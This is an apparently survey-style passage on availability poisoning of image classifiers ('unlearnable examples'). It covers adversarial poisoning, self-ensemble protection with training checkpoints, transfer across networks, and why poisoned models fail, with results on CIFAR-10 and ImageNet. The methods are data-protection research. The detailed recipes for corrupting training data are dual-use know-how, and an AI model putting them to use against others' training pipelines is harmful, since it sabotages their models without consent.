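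Both objectives have the drawback of ignoring how a model trained on the released images will behave. The two-class example of Tao and colleagues still gives a reason to expect adversarial examples to work as poisons, although some researchers thought they would fool finished models but be harmless as training data. In that example, the more damaging poison pushed weak features towards the wrong class while keeping the label. Fowl and colleagues similarly explain their results by arguing that the perturbation carries real features of another class, so training on it resembles training on mislabelled pictures. Their experiments with corrected labels and with the pattern of the model's errors, described below, support this.

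### Results on CIFAR-10

To test the poison, Fowl and colleagues trained networks on it from scratch for 100 passes over the data. They made every perturbation with a ResNet-18 surrogate but trained networks of five architectures. The table gives the networks' accuracy on clean test data.

| Trainer's network | Clean data | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Class-targeted, 4/255 | Class-targeted, 8/255 |
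|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.24% | 52.97% | 10.98% | 28.49% | 7.03% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 6.25% | 23.79% | 7.25% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.68% | 41.06% | 7.03% | 23.05% | 7.08% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90% | 42.91% | 7.16% | 20.90% | 6.22% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.31% | 33.99% | 6.11% | 20.53% | 7.15% |

The most quoted result, 6.25% accuracy for a ResNet-18, comes from the untargeted version. Error-minimising noise, the best of the earlier methods in the same comparison, left the ResNet-18 at 19.85%. Random noise within the same bound left it at 90.52%, so the damage comes almost entirely from the direction of the perturbation rather than its size. On this dataset, the choice between untargeted and class-targeted objectives makes little difference at 8/255, but at 4/255 the class-targeted poison leaves the model with roughly half the accuracy that the untargeted one does.

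The method works with several surrogate architectures. When the protector used a ResNet-50, a MobileNetV2 or a plain convolutional network, a ResNet-18 trained on the poison reached between 9.7% and 12.4% accuracy. A VGG19 surrogate produced a weaker poison, with 18.5% accuracy. The poison failed when the surrogate had been adversarially trained, and the trainer's model reached 81.8%. An adversarially trained surrogate relies on features that small perturbations can't change much, so attacking it doesn't yield the brittle features that seem to make the poison work.

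The attack algorithm also matters. The ResNet-18 reached 76.4% accuracy when the poisons were made with FGSM, which takes a single step, and 48.4% when they were made with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner loss, another standard objective for fooling trained models.

### ImageNet and the choice of target

The two objectives give very different results on the full ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-18 as the surrogate, perturbed the entire training set of more than one million images, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the perturbed images for 100 epochs.

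| Perturbation | Bound 4/255 | Bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 66.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted | 45.07% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted | 3.57% | 1.45% |

Doubling the bound lowers accuracy under the untargeted attack by about eight points, but switching to a target class lowers it to 3.57% even at the smaller bound. The untargeted result at 8/255 is only about a point below the 37.6% that gradient alignment left on ImageNet, though training in that experiment stopped after 40 passes. The class-targeted poison left 1.57% accuracy after the same number of passes.

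The derivative of cross-entropy shows where an untargeted attack tends to go. If zₖ is the network's raw score for class k and pₖ the probability it assigns to that class, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. A step that raises the loss therefore lowers the score of the true class and raises each wrong class in proportion to the probability it already has. Suppose the surrogate gives a dog picture 90% for dog, 8% for cat and 2% for the other eight classes together. The push towards cat is then four times the push towards those eight combined, and it grows as the cat probability grows. The attack ends wherever the surrogate was already inclined to err.

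An untargeted attack need not spread the images evenly over the wrong classes, and Fowl and colleagues found that on ImageNet it can push them into a relatively small number of classes. If images from fifty classes all acquire the features of one class, those features appear in the training data with fifty different labels. They would predict the label correctly only one time in fifty, so using them would do little to reduce a network's training loss, and the network may go on learning from the original content of the images. A targeted attack that assigns the wrong classes by a permutation avoids this, because the features of each class then appear with exactly one wrong label and always predict it.

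They offer this as a hypothesis, and none of their experiments varies only the spread of targets. The behaviour of the untargeted poisons does fit it. Some random starting points gave much weaker poisons than others, presumably because the starting point influences which wrong class an image ends up in. The untargeted figures above come from one of the better runs. The hypothesis also fits a result from Huang and colleagues, who gave all images of a class the same adversarial perturbation, tying the perturbation to the label, and found that the network stopped learning useful features after about 15 passes through the training data. The permutation also ties perturbations to labels, but without a shared pattern that anyone could subtract.

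### Twenty steps or 250

Huang and colleagues had tested adversarial examples as poisons a few months earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. They ran PGD for 20 steps against a ResNet-18 trained on clean data, with a separate perturbation for each image and the usual bound of 8/255. A network trained on the perturbed images still learned CIFAR-10 well. They reasoned that raising an image's loss would only increase its influence on the trainer's model.

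The objective doesn't explain the disagreement, since theirs was untargeted and so was the poison that left Fowl and colleagues with 6.25%. The perturbations weren't too small either. Each of the 20 steps could change a pixel value by a tenth of the bound, which is enough in total to cover the permitted distance twice. The obvious remaining difference is the number of steps.

Two studies measured how the number of attack steps affects the poisons. Fowl and colleagues varied the steps while keeping the surrogate fixed. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), including Fowl, asked why 250 steps behave so differently from 20. They tested class-targeted poisons and also recorded the highest clean test accuracy reached at any point in training. All figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

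| PGD steps | Untargeted, final accuracy (Fowl) | Class-targeted, final accuracy (Sandoval-Segura) | Class-targeted, highest accuracy (Sandoval-Segura) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not tested | 61.84% | 83.43% |
| 50 | 16.53% | not tested | not tested |
| 100 | 9.87% | 11.59% | 45.02% |
| 250 | 6.25% | 8.15% | 57.30% |

Ten steps make a weak poison and fifty make a strong one, so a failure at 20 is unsurprising, although neither group ran exactly 20. The class-targeted columns are harder to compare across step counts because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a ResNet-50 surrogate for 10 and 100 steps and a ResNet-18 for 250. The untargeted column doesn't have this problem and shows the same trend. Liu and colleagues describe the matter as settled, with 20 steps failing and 250 succeeding.

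Why extra steps should help is less clear, since a short attack is usually enough to fool the surrogate itself. One possibility is that they make the perturbation fool other networks as well. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave the perturbed images to four independently trained networks, which on average misclassified 17% of the images after 10 steps, 80% after 100 and 92% after 250. That matches the table. But other attacks break the pattern:

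- An attack that combined PGD with small changes of colour and shape fooled the four networks on 91% of images, yet a model trained on those images still reached 80%.
- A version of PGD with momentum, meaning that each step also carries forward part of the previous ones, fooled them on only 38% after 250 steps, and the model trained on its images ended at 12.4%.

Fooling many networks is therefore neither enough to make a strong poison nor necessary for one.

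The two camps also measured accuracy at different times, as the last column of the table shows. In the run with 250 steps, test accuracy rose to 57.3% by the eighth pass over the data before falling to 8.2%. Huang and colleagues wanted a poison that worked throughout training, and error-minimising noise does better by that standard. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested it, the highest accuracy was 33.8%. They recommend judging poisons by the highest accuracy reached during training, because a trainer who stops at the right moment keeps the better model.

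A trainer needs clean images to find that moment, because any part of the released data held back for checking is also perturbed. For a closely related poison, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on held-back perturbed images mostly stayed close to training accuracy, so it did not indicate when to stop. The final accuracy is therefore the more realistic figure for a trainer who has only the protected data. A trainer with even a few hundred trustworthy clean images could tell when to stop.

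### What the protector needs

The method requires a surrogate trained on suitable clean data. Fowl and colleagues consider this one of its two main limitations. The other is that adversarial training largely undoes the poison's effect. A social media company has the data to train a surrogate, but an individual with only a folder of selfies would have to use a model published by someone else, as the ImageNet experiment did. Fowl and colleagues think the requirement could be loosened, since adversarial examples often transfer between models and sometimes between datasets.

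Making the poison takes roughly twenty times as much computation as the training run it is meant to spoil. Each PGD step takes about as much work as one training step on the same image, and eight runs of 250 steps over 50,000 images come to 100 million steps. That equals 2,000 passes over CIFAR-10, whereas the trainer's own model needs about 100. Fowl and colleagues report about six hours on four graphics cards for CIFAR-10, and say that a ready-made surrogate and a single run would cut the computation about eightfold. By comparison, DeepConfuse takes several days.

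Liu and colleagues timed several methods on CIFAR-10 using the same hardware. Adversarial poisoning took about 40,000 seconds (eleven hours), compared with 1,650 seconds for error-minimising noise and 41 seconds for their own method, which uses a linear classifier as the surrogate. Adversarial poisoning therefore took about 0.8 seconds for each of the 50,000 images, which is manageable for one person protecting a hundred small pictures but would be a significant computing load for a platform that receives millions of large ones every day.

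The poison also weakens quickly as the perturbation bound shrinks. At 2/255, where the perturbation is harder to see, Chen and colleagues ran four restarts of 250 steps, and a ResNet-18 still reached 41.4% accuracy. The average over five architectures was 45.1%. A protector who cares a lot about image quality therefore gets much less protection from this method.

### Later comparisons

Adversarial poisoning, also called AP, TAP or AdvPoison, has become a standard baseline. Its measured strength varies depending on who trains the model. The table lists results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including those from *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

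| Measured by | Version of the poison | Length of training | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | Untargeted | 100 passes | 94.56% | 6.25% |
| Fowl and colleagues | Class-targeted | 100 passes | 94.56% | 7.25% |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Class-targeted | 100 passes | not given | 8.15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not specified | 200 passes | 94.45% | 11.21% |
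| Liu and colleagues | Class-targeted | 100 passes | 91.45% | 19.11% |

The last two rows differ by eight points, although the method is nominally the same. The training recipes differ in learning rate and length, and the lower clean accuracy in the last row suggests that its training was less thorough in general. Liu and colleagues also trained without flips or crops, and the poisoned model then reached 35.9%.

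That spread is wider than many of the margins reported for newer methods. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, their own method reduces accuracy to 9.95%, just over a point lower than adversarial poisoning does, while error-minimising noise reduces it to 24.17%. Liu and colleagues rank self-ensemble protection first at 8.94% and their linear method second at 12.87%, with adversarial poisoning in the middle, ahead of error-minimising noise (24.82%) and NTGA (30.22%). Since random guessing gives 10%, there is little left to gain against an ordinary network with standard training.

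The poison is less effective against unusual networks. Zhu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a large network of a different design from the convolutional ones above, on the same poison, and it reached 24.2% accuracy. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, reached 31.4%. The poison barely affected fully connected networks with two and three layers, which reached 55.8% and 61.0%, against 56.2% and 62.1% on clean data. Error-minimising noise held those two networks to about 30%. A trainer gains little from switching to them, though, because their accuracy is poor even on clean data.

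## Strengthening poisons with training checkpoints

Adversarial poisoning attacks one finished surrogate, but the poison has to affect a network that is still training. Self-ensemble protection (SEP), which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, therefore attacks the surrogate at many stages of its training. The protector searches for a perturbation that makes all the saved copies of the network from these stages, called checkpoints, misclassify the image.

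### Images misclassified throughout training

Chen and colleagues say that, just as adversarial examples expose the weaknesses of a finished model, slightly altered images that a network misclassifies throughout training expose the weaknesses of the training run. A network trained normally does not learn to classify these images correctly, so a network trained on them will tend not to learn to classify normal ones. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

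On CIFAR-10 the protector works as follows:

1. Train one ResNet-18 on the clean images for 120 passes and save n evenly spaced checkpoints. With n = 30, that means one checkpoint every four passes.
2. Choose wrong classes g(y) as in class-targeted poisoning, but five places down the list instead of three.
3. For every checkpoint θₖ, compute the gradient of the loss on the wrong class with respect to the pixels, and add up the n gradients.
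4. Take one PGD step that lowers this summed loss.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps 30 times, then release the image with its original label.

The third and fourth steps are

$$G(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\nabla_x L(\theta_k,x,g(y)),\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,G(x^{t})\right)$$

With a single checkpoint from the end of training, this is essentially the class-targeted version of adversarial poisoning.

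Chen and colleagues checked whether the images stay misclassified while a different network trains. During training, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG16 mostly misclassified images made with a ResNet-18. For comparison, they used autoregressive noise, a pattern generated by a simple numerical rule without a surrogate. The networks recognised images with that noise about as well as clean ones. Autoregressive noise is still a strong poison. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on it reached only 11.7% accuracy. Persistent misclassification may therefore explain why SEP works, but a poison can be strong without it.

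### Why one run can replace many models

Attackers have long used several models at once to make adversarial examples that transfer. This helps only if the models' gradients differ. The usual measure of this difference is the cosine between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a protector has 30 models whose gradients are equally long. If the gradients are identical, 29 of the models are redundant. If the gradients are all at right angles to each other, a small step along one does almost nothing to the other 29 models, but a small step along their sum makes some progress against all 30, because the sum has a cosine of 1/√30, or about 0.18, with each gradient.

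Training 30 models takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested whether checkpoints from a single run differ enough to replace them. They computed gradients on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two groups of models, one with five architectures and one with a single ResNet-18 after 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120 passes over the training data. In both groups, the average absolute cosine between pairs of gradients was close to zero. Checkpoints trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet gave the same result. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had treated the checkpoints of one run as similar.

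A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, since useless random directions would also have a low cosine. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values have an average absolute cosine of about 0.014. The strength of the finished poison is a better test.

### Feature alignment

Checkpoints also supply an image's features, the list of numbers that a classifier's last layer turns into one score per class. In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described how, late in training, the features of all images in a class gather closely around their mean, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean. They called this neural collapse.

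SEP uses it by pulling each image's features towards the mean of the wrong class:

$$c_k(j)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_j|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}_j}h_k(x),\qquad F_k(x)=\nabla_x\,\lVert h_k(x)-c_k(g(y))\rVert$$

- hₖ(x) is the list of features that checkpoint k computes for image x.
- 𝒯ⱼ is the set of training images in class j, and cₖ(j) is the mean of their features.
- ‖·‖ is the mean squared difference.
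- Fₖ(x) replaces the cross-entropy gradient of checkpoint k in the sum.

The change adds almost no computation, because the checkpoints compute these features anyway. It probably helps because the cross-entropy gradient becomes small once a checkpoint is confident in the wrong class, while the distance to the class mean can still shrink. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Neural collapse occurs late in training, so the means from early checkpoints probably describe their classes less well.

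### Variance reduction

*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, by Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), had also reported very low cosine similarities between the gradients of different architectures, but treated them as a problem. If the models' gradients point in very different directions, an attacker who follows their average may produce an image that fools only the models used to make it. They compared this to overfitting, with the attacker's own models as the training data and the unknown model as the test data.

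Their remedy, which Chen and colleagues adopted, is to rehearse each step. At the current image xᵗ, the protector computes the gradient Fₖ(xᵗ) of every checkpoint and their mean, F̄(xᵗ). Then, starting from x̂₀ = xᵗ with a running total u = 0, the protector takes M trial steps. Each one picks a checkpoint k at random and applies

$$u\leftarrow u+F_k(\hat x_m)-\left(F_k(x^t)-\bar F(x^t)\right),\qquad \hat x_{m+1}=\Pi\left(\hat x_m-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,u\right)$$

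After M trial steps, the protector discards the trial images and uses u to take one real step from xᵗ.

The term in brackets is the difference between checkpoint k's gradient and the mean gradient at the starting point, and subtracting it removes most of what is specific to that checkpoint. On the first trial step x̂₀ equals xᵗ, so u is exactly the mean gradient whichever checkpoint is drawn. Each later trial step adds the mean gradient plus the change in one checkpoint's gradient since the start. The total therefore includes gradient information from slightly further along the path, and no single checkpoint dominates it.

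### What each part adds

Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 2/255, a quarter of the usual bound. The 30-model ensemble had five architectures, each trained from six random starts. The last column gives the average accuracy of five networks trained on the poison: ResNet-18, SENet-18, VGG16, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet.

| Method | Passes to train surrogates | Gradients per image | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Average, five networks |
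|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning | 40 | 1,000 | 41.35% | 45.1% |
| Ensemble of 30 separate models | 3,600 | 900 | 16.32% | 19.9% |
| 30 checkpoints | 120 | 900 | 19.92% | 21.3% |
| 30 checkpoints, feature alignment | 120 | 900 | 16.91% | 19.8% |
| 15 checkpoints, feature alignment, variance reduction | 120 | 900 | 14.68% | 17.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the checkpoints. They halve the accuracy that adversarial poisoning leaves, with about the same total computation, so at this bound it is much better to spread the gradient steps over many versions of a network than to take more steps against one. On the ResNet-18, thirty separate models do better than thirty checkpoints by 3.6 points. Feature alignment nearly closes that gap, and variance reduction takes SEP past the ensemble. However, the ensemble had neither refinement and might have improved with them too.

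SEP needs one-thirtieth of the ensemble's computation to train the surrogates, but as much as the ensemble to make the perturbations. If each gradient counts as one training step, SEP takes the equivalent of 1,020 passes over the data and the ensemble takes 4,500. SEP therefore needs about a quarter of the ensemble's computation overall, but still more than eight times that of one ordinary training run of 120 passes.

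Chen and colleagues also varied the number of checkpoints from 3 to 120. Adding checkpoints strengthened the poison up to about 30, but going from 30 to 120 did not reliably help.

### Results at the usual bound

At 8/255, adversarial poisoning leaves little room for improvement, and SEP's advantage is small. The table gives clean test accuracy after training on each poison. On clean data these networks reach about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100.

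| Dataset | Trainer's network | Adversarial poisoning, 8/255 | SEP, 8/255 | SEP, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 6.25% | 4.73% | 14.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 6.88% | 5.61% | 23.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 6.22% | 3.76% | 15.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 3.49% | 2.65% | 21.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 4.46% | 3.15% | 66.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 3.57% | 2.43% | 21.85% |

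The exception is the VGG16 on CIFAR-100, which lost only about eight points of accuracy at 2/255. Although a ResNet-18's checkpoints differ from one another, they share one architecture, so poisons made with them can have little effect on a different one at such a small bound.

Other groups measured somewhat higher accuracies at 8/255. Wang and colleagues found 9.4% for both a ResNet-18 and a VGG19, averaged over three runs, and Liu and colleagues found 8.94%. Both are about twice Chen and colleagues' figure for the ResNet-18, but a model with 9% accuracy is no more useful than one with 5%. Countermeasures raise accuracy far more. In Wang and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression before training brought the ResNet-18 back to 81%. Adversarial training has a similar effect unless the protector also changes one pixel per image by an unlimited amount.

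A trainer may also notice that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues held back 2,500 protected images and found that accuracy on them was a poor guide to when to stop training. They suggest, however, that an unusually large gap between this accuracy and training accuracy may be a sign that somebody has perturbed the data. They did not build a detector or measure how often clean data produce such gaps. Even with a reliable detector, the trainer would still have to treat the images before they were useful.

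### Transfer to other networks

In 2026, Wang and colleagues used five checkpoints from one ResNet-18 in their method DUNE, which perturbs pixels and colours separately. The pixel perturbations alone reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 28.6% when made with a single model and 12.8% when made with the five checkpoints. For a VGG19, which was not used to make the poison, the figures were 30.6% and 16.1%. This is cleaner evidence for checkpoints than SEP's comparison with adversarial poisoning, because the rest of the method stayed the same. Using too many models made DUNE worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a harder optimisation problem. The full method also limited two small vision transformers to about 13% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

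Other recent methods keep one surrogate and change the objective. The Bayes-error perturbations in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation*, made with a ResNet-18, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 68 points on average across several architectures, about the same drop as on the ResNet-18 itself. However, the ResNet-18 still reached about 28% accuracy, well above SEP's result.

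*DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) perturbs a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes an image as 512 numbers describing its overall content and a second code for fine detail, then rebuilds the image from both. The protector changes the 512 numbers to lower a surrogate's training loss, as with error-minimising noise, and the rebuilt image shows slight shifts in lighting or tone instead of grain. Perturbations made with a ResNet-18 also worked against VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and beat three kinds of error-minimising noise on each. For one picture of a dog, networks of every architecture relied on the dog's face when trained on clean data and on other regions when trained on protected data. The comparison with other poisons did not include SEP or adversarial poisoning, so it does not show whether DiffUE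 transfers better than they do.

Perturbations can fail to transfer even between networks of the same design. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, made perturbations against a network with one set of pretrained weights and found that they worked poorly when the trainer started from different weights.

### Transfer to new images, labels and tasks

Like adversarial poisoning, SEP can protect new uploads one at a time. However, each upload needs about 900 gradient computations, and a person without the hardware would have to send private pictures to someone else's server to protect them. A trained generator perturbs an image in a single pass. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* trained a generator on a random part of the dataset and then used it to perturb the whole dataset, including images the generator had never seen, and the poison remained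 effective.

New pictures from the same dataset are an easy case. Li, Cai and colleagues, in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, also test pictures in a different style, with different classes, or at a different resolution. Their generator, VTG, trains on artificially altered images as well as the originals, so that it does not depend on one kind of picture. It also learns to match each perturbation to its label directly, by minimising

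$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(S_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(S_{i,k})}$$

where S is a similarity score between perturbation i and label k, B is the number of images in the batch and K the number of classes. The loss is low when each perturbation resembles its own label more than any other. The picture itself does not appear in the formula, which is how VTG reduces its reliance on image content. In the tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, including those with classes the generator had not trained on, models trained on VTG's images did no better than random guessing.

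The trainer may also use the images for a task other than the classification the protector expected. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) found that perturbations made against supervised training lose nearly all their effect under unsupervised learning, which needs no labels. *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (2025) therefore uses meta-learning to train a generator for several vision tasks at once. Perturbations optimised for a single task transfer unevenly to others. *When Priors Backfire* applied perturbations optimised for CIFAR-10 classification to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, and they reduced performance on only some classes.

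## Why models trained on the poison fail

Adversarial poisoning, error-minimising noise and autoregressive noise are generated in very different ways, but a network trained on any of them fits its training images and fails on ordinary ones. Researchers disagree about what the network learns from the perturbations. Fowl and colleagues think it learns real features of other classes under the wrong labels, while Yu and colleagues think it learns an arbitrary pattern that correlates with the label. Two groups proposed more general explanations in 2026.

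### Real features with the wrong labels

TensorClog and error-minimising noise were meant to leave a network with little to learn, so Fowl and colleagues first checked whether networks train on adversarial poisons at all. A ResNet-18 learned to classify 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but it classified only 6.16% of their clean originals correctly, about the same as its 6.25% on test images. Ordinary overfitting is different, because an overfitted network does well on the images it has seen. Here, removing a perturbation of at most eight steps per pixel value is enough to change the network's prediction, which makes the clean images adversarial examples for the poisoned network.

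Training on images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations hardly lowers accuracy, even though the noise also makes the images less natural. Adversarial images therefore probably don't poison a model just by being unlike natural ones. Fowl and colleagues looked instead for evidence that the perturbations carry useful features of the wrong class.

In the class-targeted poison, cat pictures are perturbed towards "frog" but keep the label "cat". A network that learns frog features under the label "cat" should classify clean frogs as cats, and the poisoned network did. Across all ten classes, its mistakes on clean test images matched the pattern of the attack on the surrogate, which was a different network.

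Next they relabelled the poisoned images, giving each one the class that the surrogate assigned to it after the attack, so almost every label now looked wrong to a person. A ResNet-18 trained on this set reached 78.98% on clean test images, up from 6.25%. When they used the surrogate's full list of class probabilities as the label, the network reached 75.69%. A trainer cannot use this relabelling as a countermeasure, because it requires the protector's surrogate.

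These labels come from a trained network, so they might pass on what it learned regardless of what the images contain. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 surrogate label photographs of house numbers from SVHN and trained new networks on the result. The ResNet-18 reached 30.19% on CIFAR-10 and a GoogLeNet reached 40.71%. Random guessing would give 10%, so the labels do carry some information, but most of the gain from relabelling must come from the images.

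One experiment removed every cat picture from the relabelled, class-targeted set. The network trained on the rest could still recognise clean cats, even though cat features had appeared in its training data only as perturbations on aeroplane pictures, which the attack pushes towards "cat". It failed on frogs because the only images labelled "frog" had been the perturbed cat pictures. It tended to classify frogs as trucks, because the frog pictures in the training set were labelled "truck".

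### Non-robust features

The relabelling trick comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

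$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. The weak features in Tao and colleagues' two-class example are of this kind, because a shift of 0.02 changes their mean from 0.01 to −0.01.

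To test whether such features are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a standard network assigned it to another class t, labelled it t, and trained a new network on the result. When t was chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. When t was determined by the original class, it reached 43.7%. The second result is more surprising because what a person can see in those images was consistently paired with a wrong label, so a network that relied on it would have scored close to zero.

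Class-targeted adversarial poisoning perturbs each image towards another class but keeps its original label. During training, both the visible content and the non-robust features predict that label, but on clean images they predict different labels. The network's accuracy of about 7% on clean images means that it relies mostly on the non-robust features.

This would also explain why a poison made with one ResNet-18 harms networks of other designs. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images, as one would expect if networks of different designs pick up similar non-robust features.

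Some adversarial examples do not work like this. Yu and colleagues credit Preetum Nakkiran, along with Fowl and colleagues, with pointing out that adversarial examples can serve as availability attacks. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Nakkiran, but for adversarial examples built not to transfer to other networks. A new network cannot learn a good classifier from these. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. A poison made of them would contain no features of the wrong class. This may partly explain why images made with ten PGD steps, which fooled few other networks, make a weak poison.

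*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural ones are. It argues that if they were, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This matters little to someone protecting their data, because the poison only has to mislead a network that is learning to classify.

### Shortcuts

Yu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone, labelling each with the class of its image. A linear classifier has one weight per pixel value and class, so it can add up evidence from individual pixels but cannot recognise a shape wherever it appears. It reached 100% training accuracy on the perturbations from DeepConfuse, NTGA, error-minimising noise and class-targeted adversarial examples, and 91.5% on those from untargeted adversarial examples, compared with 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10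 images. Replacing the surrogate's ReLU units, which make a network piecewise linear, barely changed the result.

A perturbation is much easier to learn than the content of a picture, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the network uses it as a shortcut. The standard example of a shortcut is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them and fails when the grass is missing. In a poisoned dataset, the perturbation plays the same role as the grass but is too faint for a person to notice.

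To see whether a separable pattern is enough by itself, they made one without a surrogate or any image data:

1. Assign each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class.
3. Copy each coordinate of the point into an 8-by-8 block of pixels, and arrange the blocks as a picture.
4. Scale the picture down until its typical pixel value is about 6/255, and add it to the image.

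A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reached 13.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and other networks ranged from 10.6% (DenseNet-121) to 28.3% (VGG-11). The noise took under three seconds to make, compared with about 4,100 seconds for adversarial examples on the same machine. It has to be built in blocks, because when Yu and colleagues gave each pixel its own coordinate, the trainer's random crops and flips destroyed the pattern and test accuracy stayed high.

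This noise is unrelated to cats or frogs, so mislabelled features cannot explain why it works and can explain at most one family of poisons.

### Patterns that mean something on clean images

The two explanations are compatible for adversarial poisoning. The class-targeted attack pushes every cat picture towards "frog", so the perturbations on cat pictures resemble one another, and a linear classifier can predict the label "cat" from them. The added frog features are also a shortcut in the ordinary sense, because they predict the label "cat" in the training data but not elsewhere.

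A network that relies on an arbitrary pattern should score near chance on clean pictures, because the pattern is absent from them. A network that has learned to associate frog features with the label "cat" should score below chance, because clean frog pictures contain those features. Measured accuracies on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, fit this. A ResNet-18 scored 6–7% after training with adversarial poisoning, 13.5% with synthetic noise and about 20% with error-minimising noise.

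### Is a linear pattern necessary?

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, tested the shortcut explanation on eleven poisons and found a counterexample. A linear classifier fitted autoregressive noise with only 39.6% accuracy, compared with 53.9% on clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise reached only 13.8%. Since a small convolutional network can separate the noise by class, they suggest that the perturbations have to be simple but need not be linearly separable.

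The trainer's network also never sees a perturbation by itself, so they repeated the linear fit on the perturbed images. Two further tests looked at what the poison does to a network:

- **Projection.** Fit a linear classifier to the perturbed images, which gives one list of 3,072 weights per class. Remove from every image its component along those ten directions, then train a ResNet-18 as usual. If a linear shortcut caused the failure, accuracy should recover.
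- **A new last layer.** Train a ResNet-18 on the poison and freeze everything except the last layer, which turns features into class scores. Train a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. If accuracy is high, the frozen part had learned something useful about the pictures.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

| Training data | Linear fit, perturbed images | Test accuracy | Test accuracy after projection | Test accuracy with a new last layer |
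|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.9% | 94.4% | 90.2% | not given |
| Adversarial poisoning | 62.4% | 8.0% | 14.7% | 70.0% |
| Error-minimising, one per image | 100% | 24.6% | 65.2% | 39.6% |
| Error-minimising, one per class | 100% | 14.5% | 90.0% | 34.1% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 100% | 25.8% | 88.0% | 43.3% |
| Autoregressive noise | 54.0% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 58.7% |
| None (untrained network) | – | – | – | 36.0% |

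The shortcut explanation fits error-minimising noise well. A linear classifier can predict the label from the perturbed images. Removing ten of the 3,072 directions in pixel space restores much of the lost accuracy, and nearly all of it when every image in a class shares one perturbation. The frozen features of a network trained on the poisoned images are hardly better than those of an untrained network, so the trained network learned the noise and almost nothing about the pictures.

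Adversarial poisoning gives nearly the opposite result. The linear classifier does little better on the perturbed images than on clean ones, and projection hardly helps. But replacing the last layer raises the network's accuracy to 70%, and its features kept improving throughout training while its test accuracy stayed low. The network had learned to tell the classes apart but gave them the wrong labels, which a new last layer can correct. A meaningless shortcut would not explain these results.

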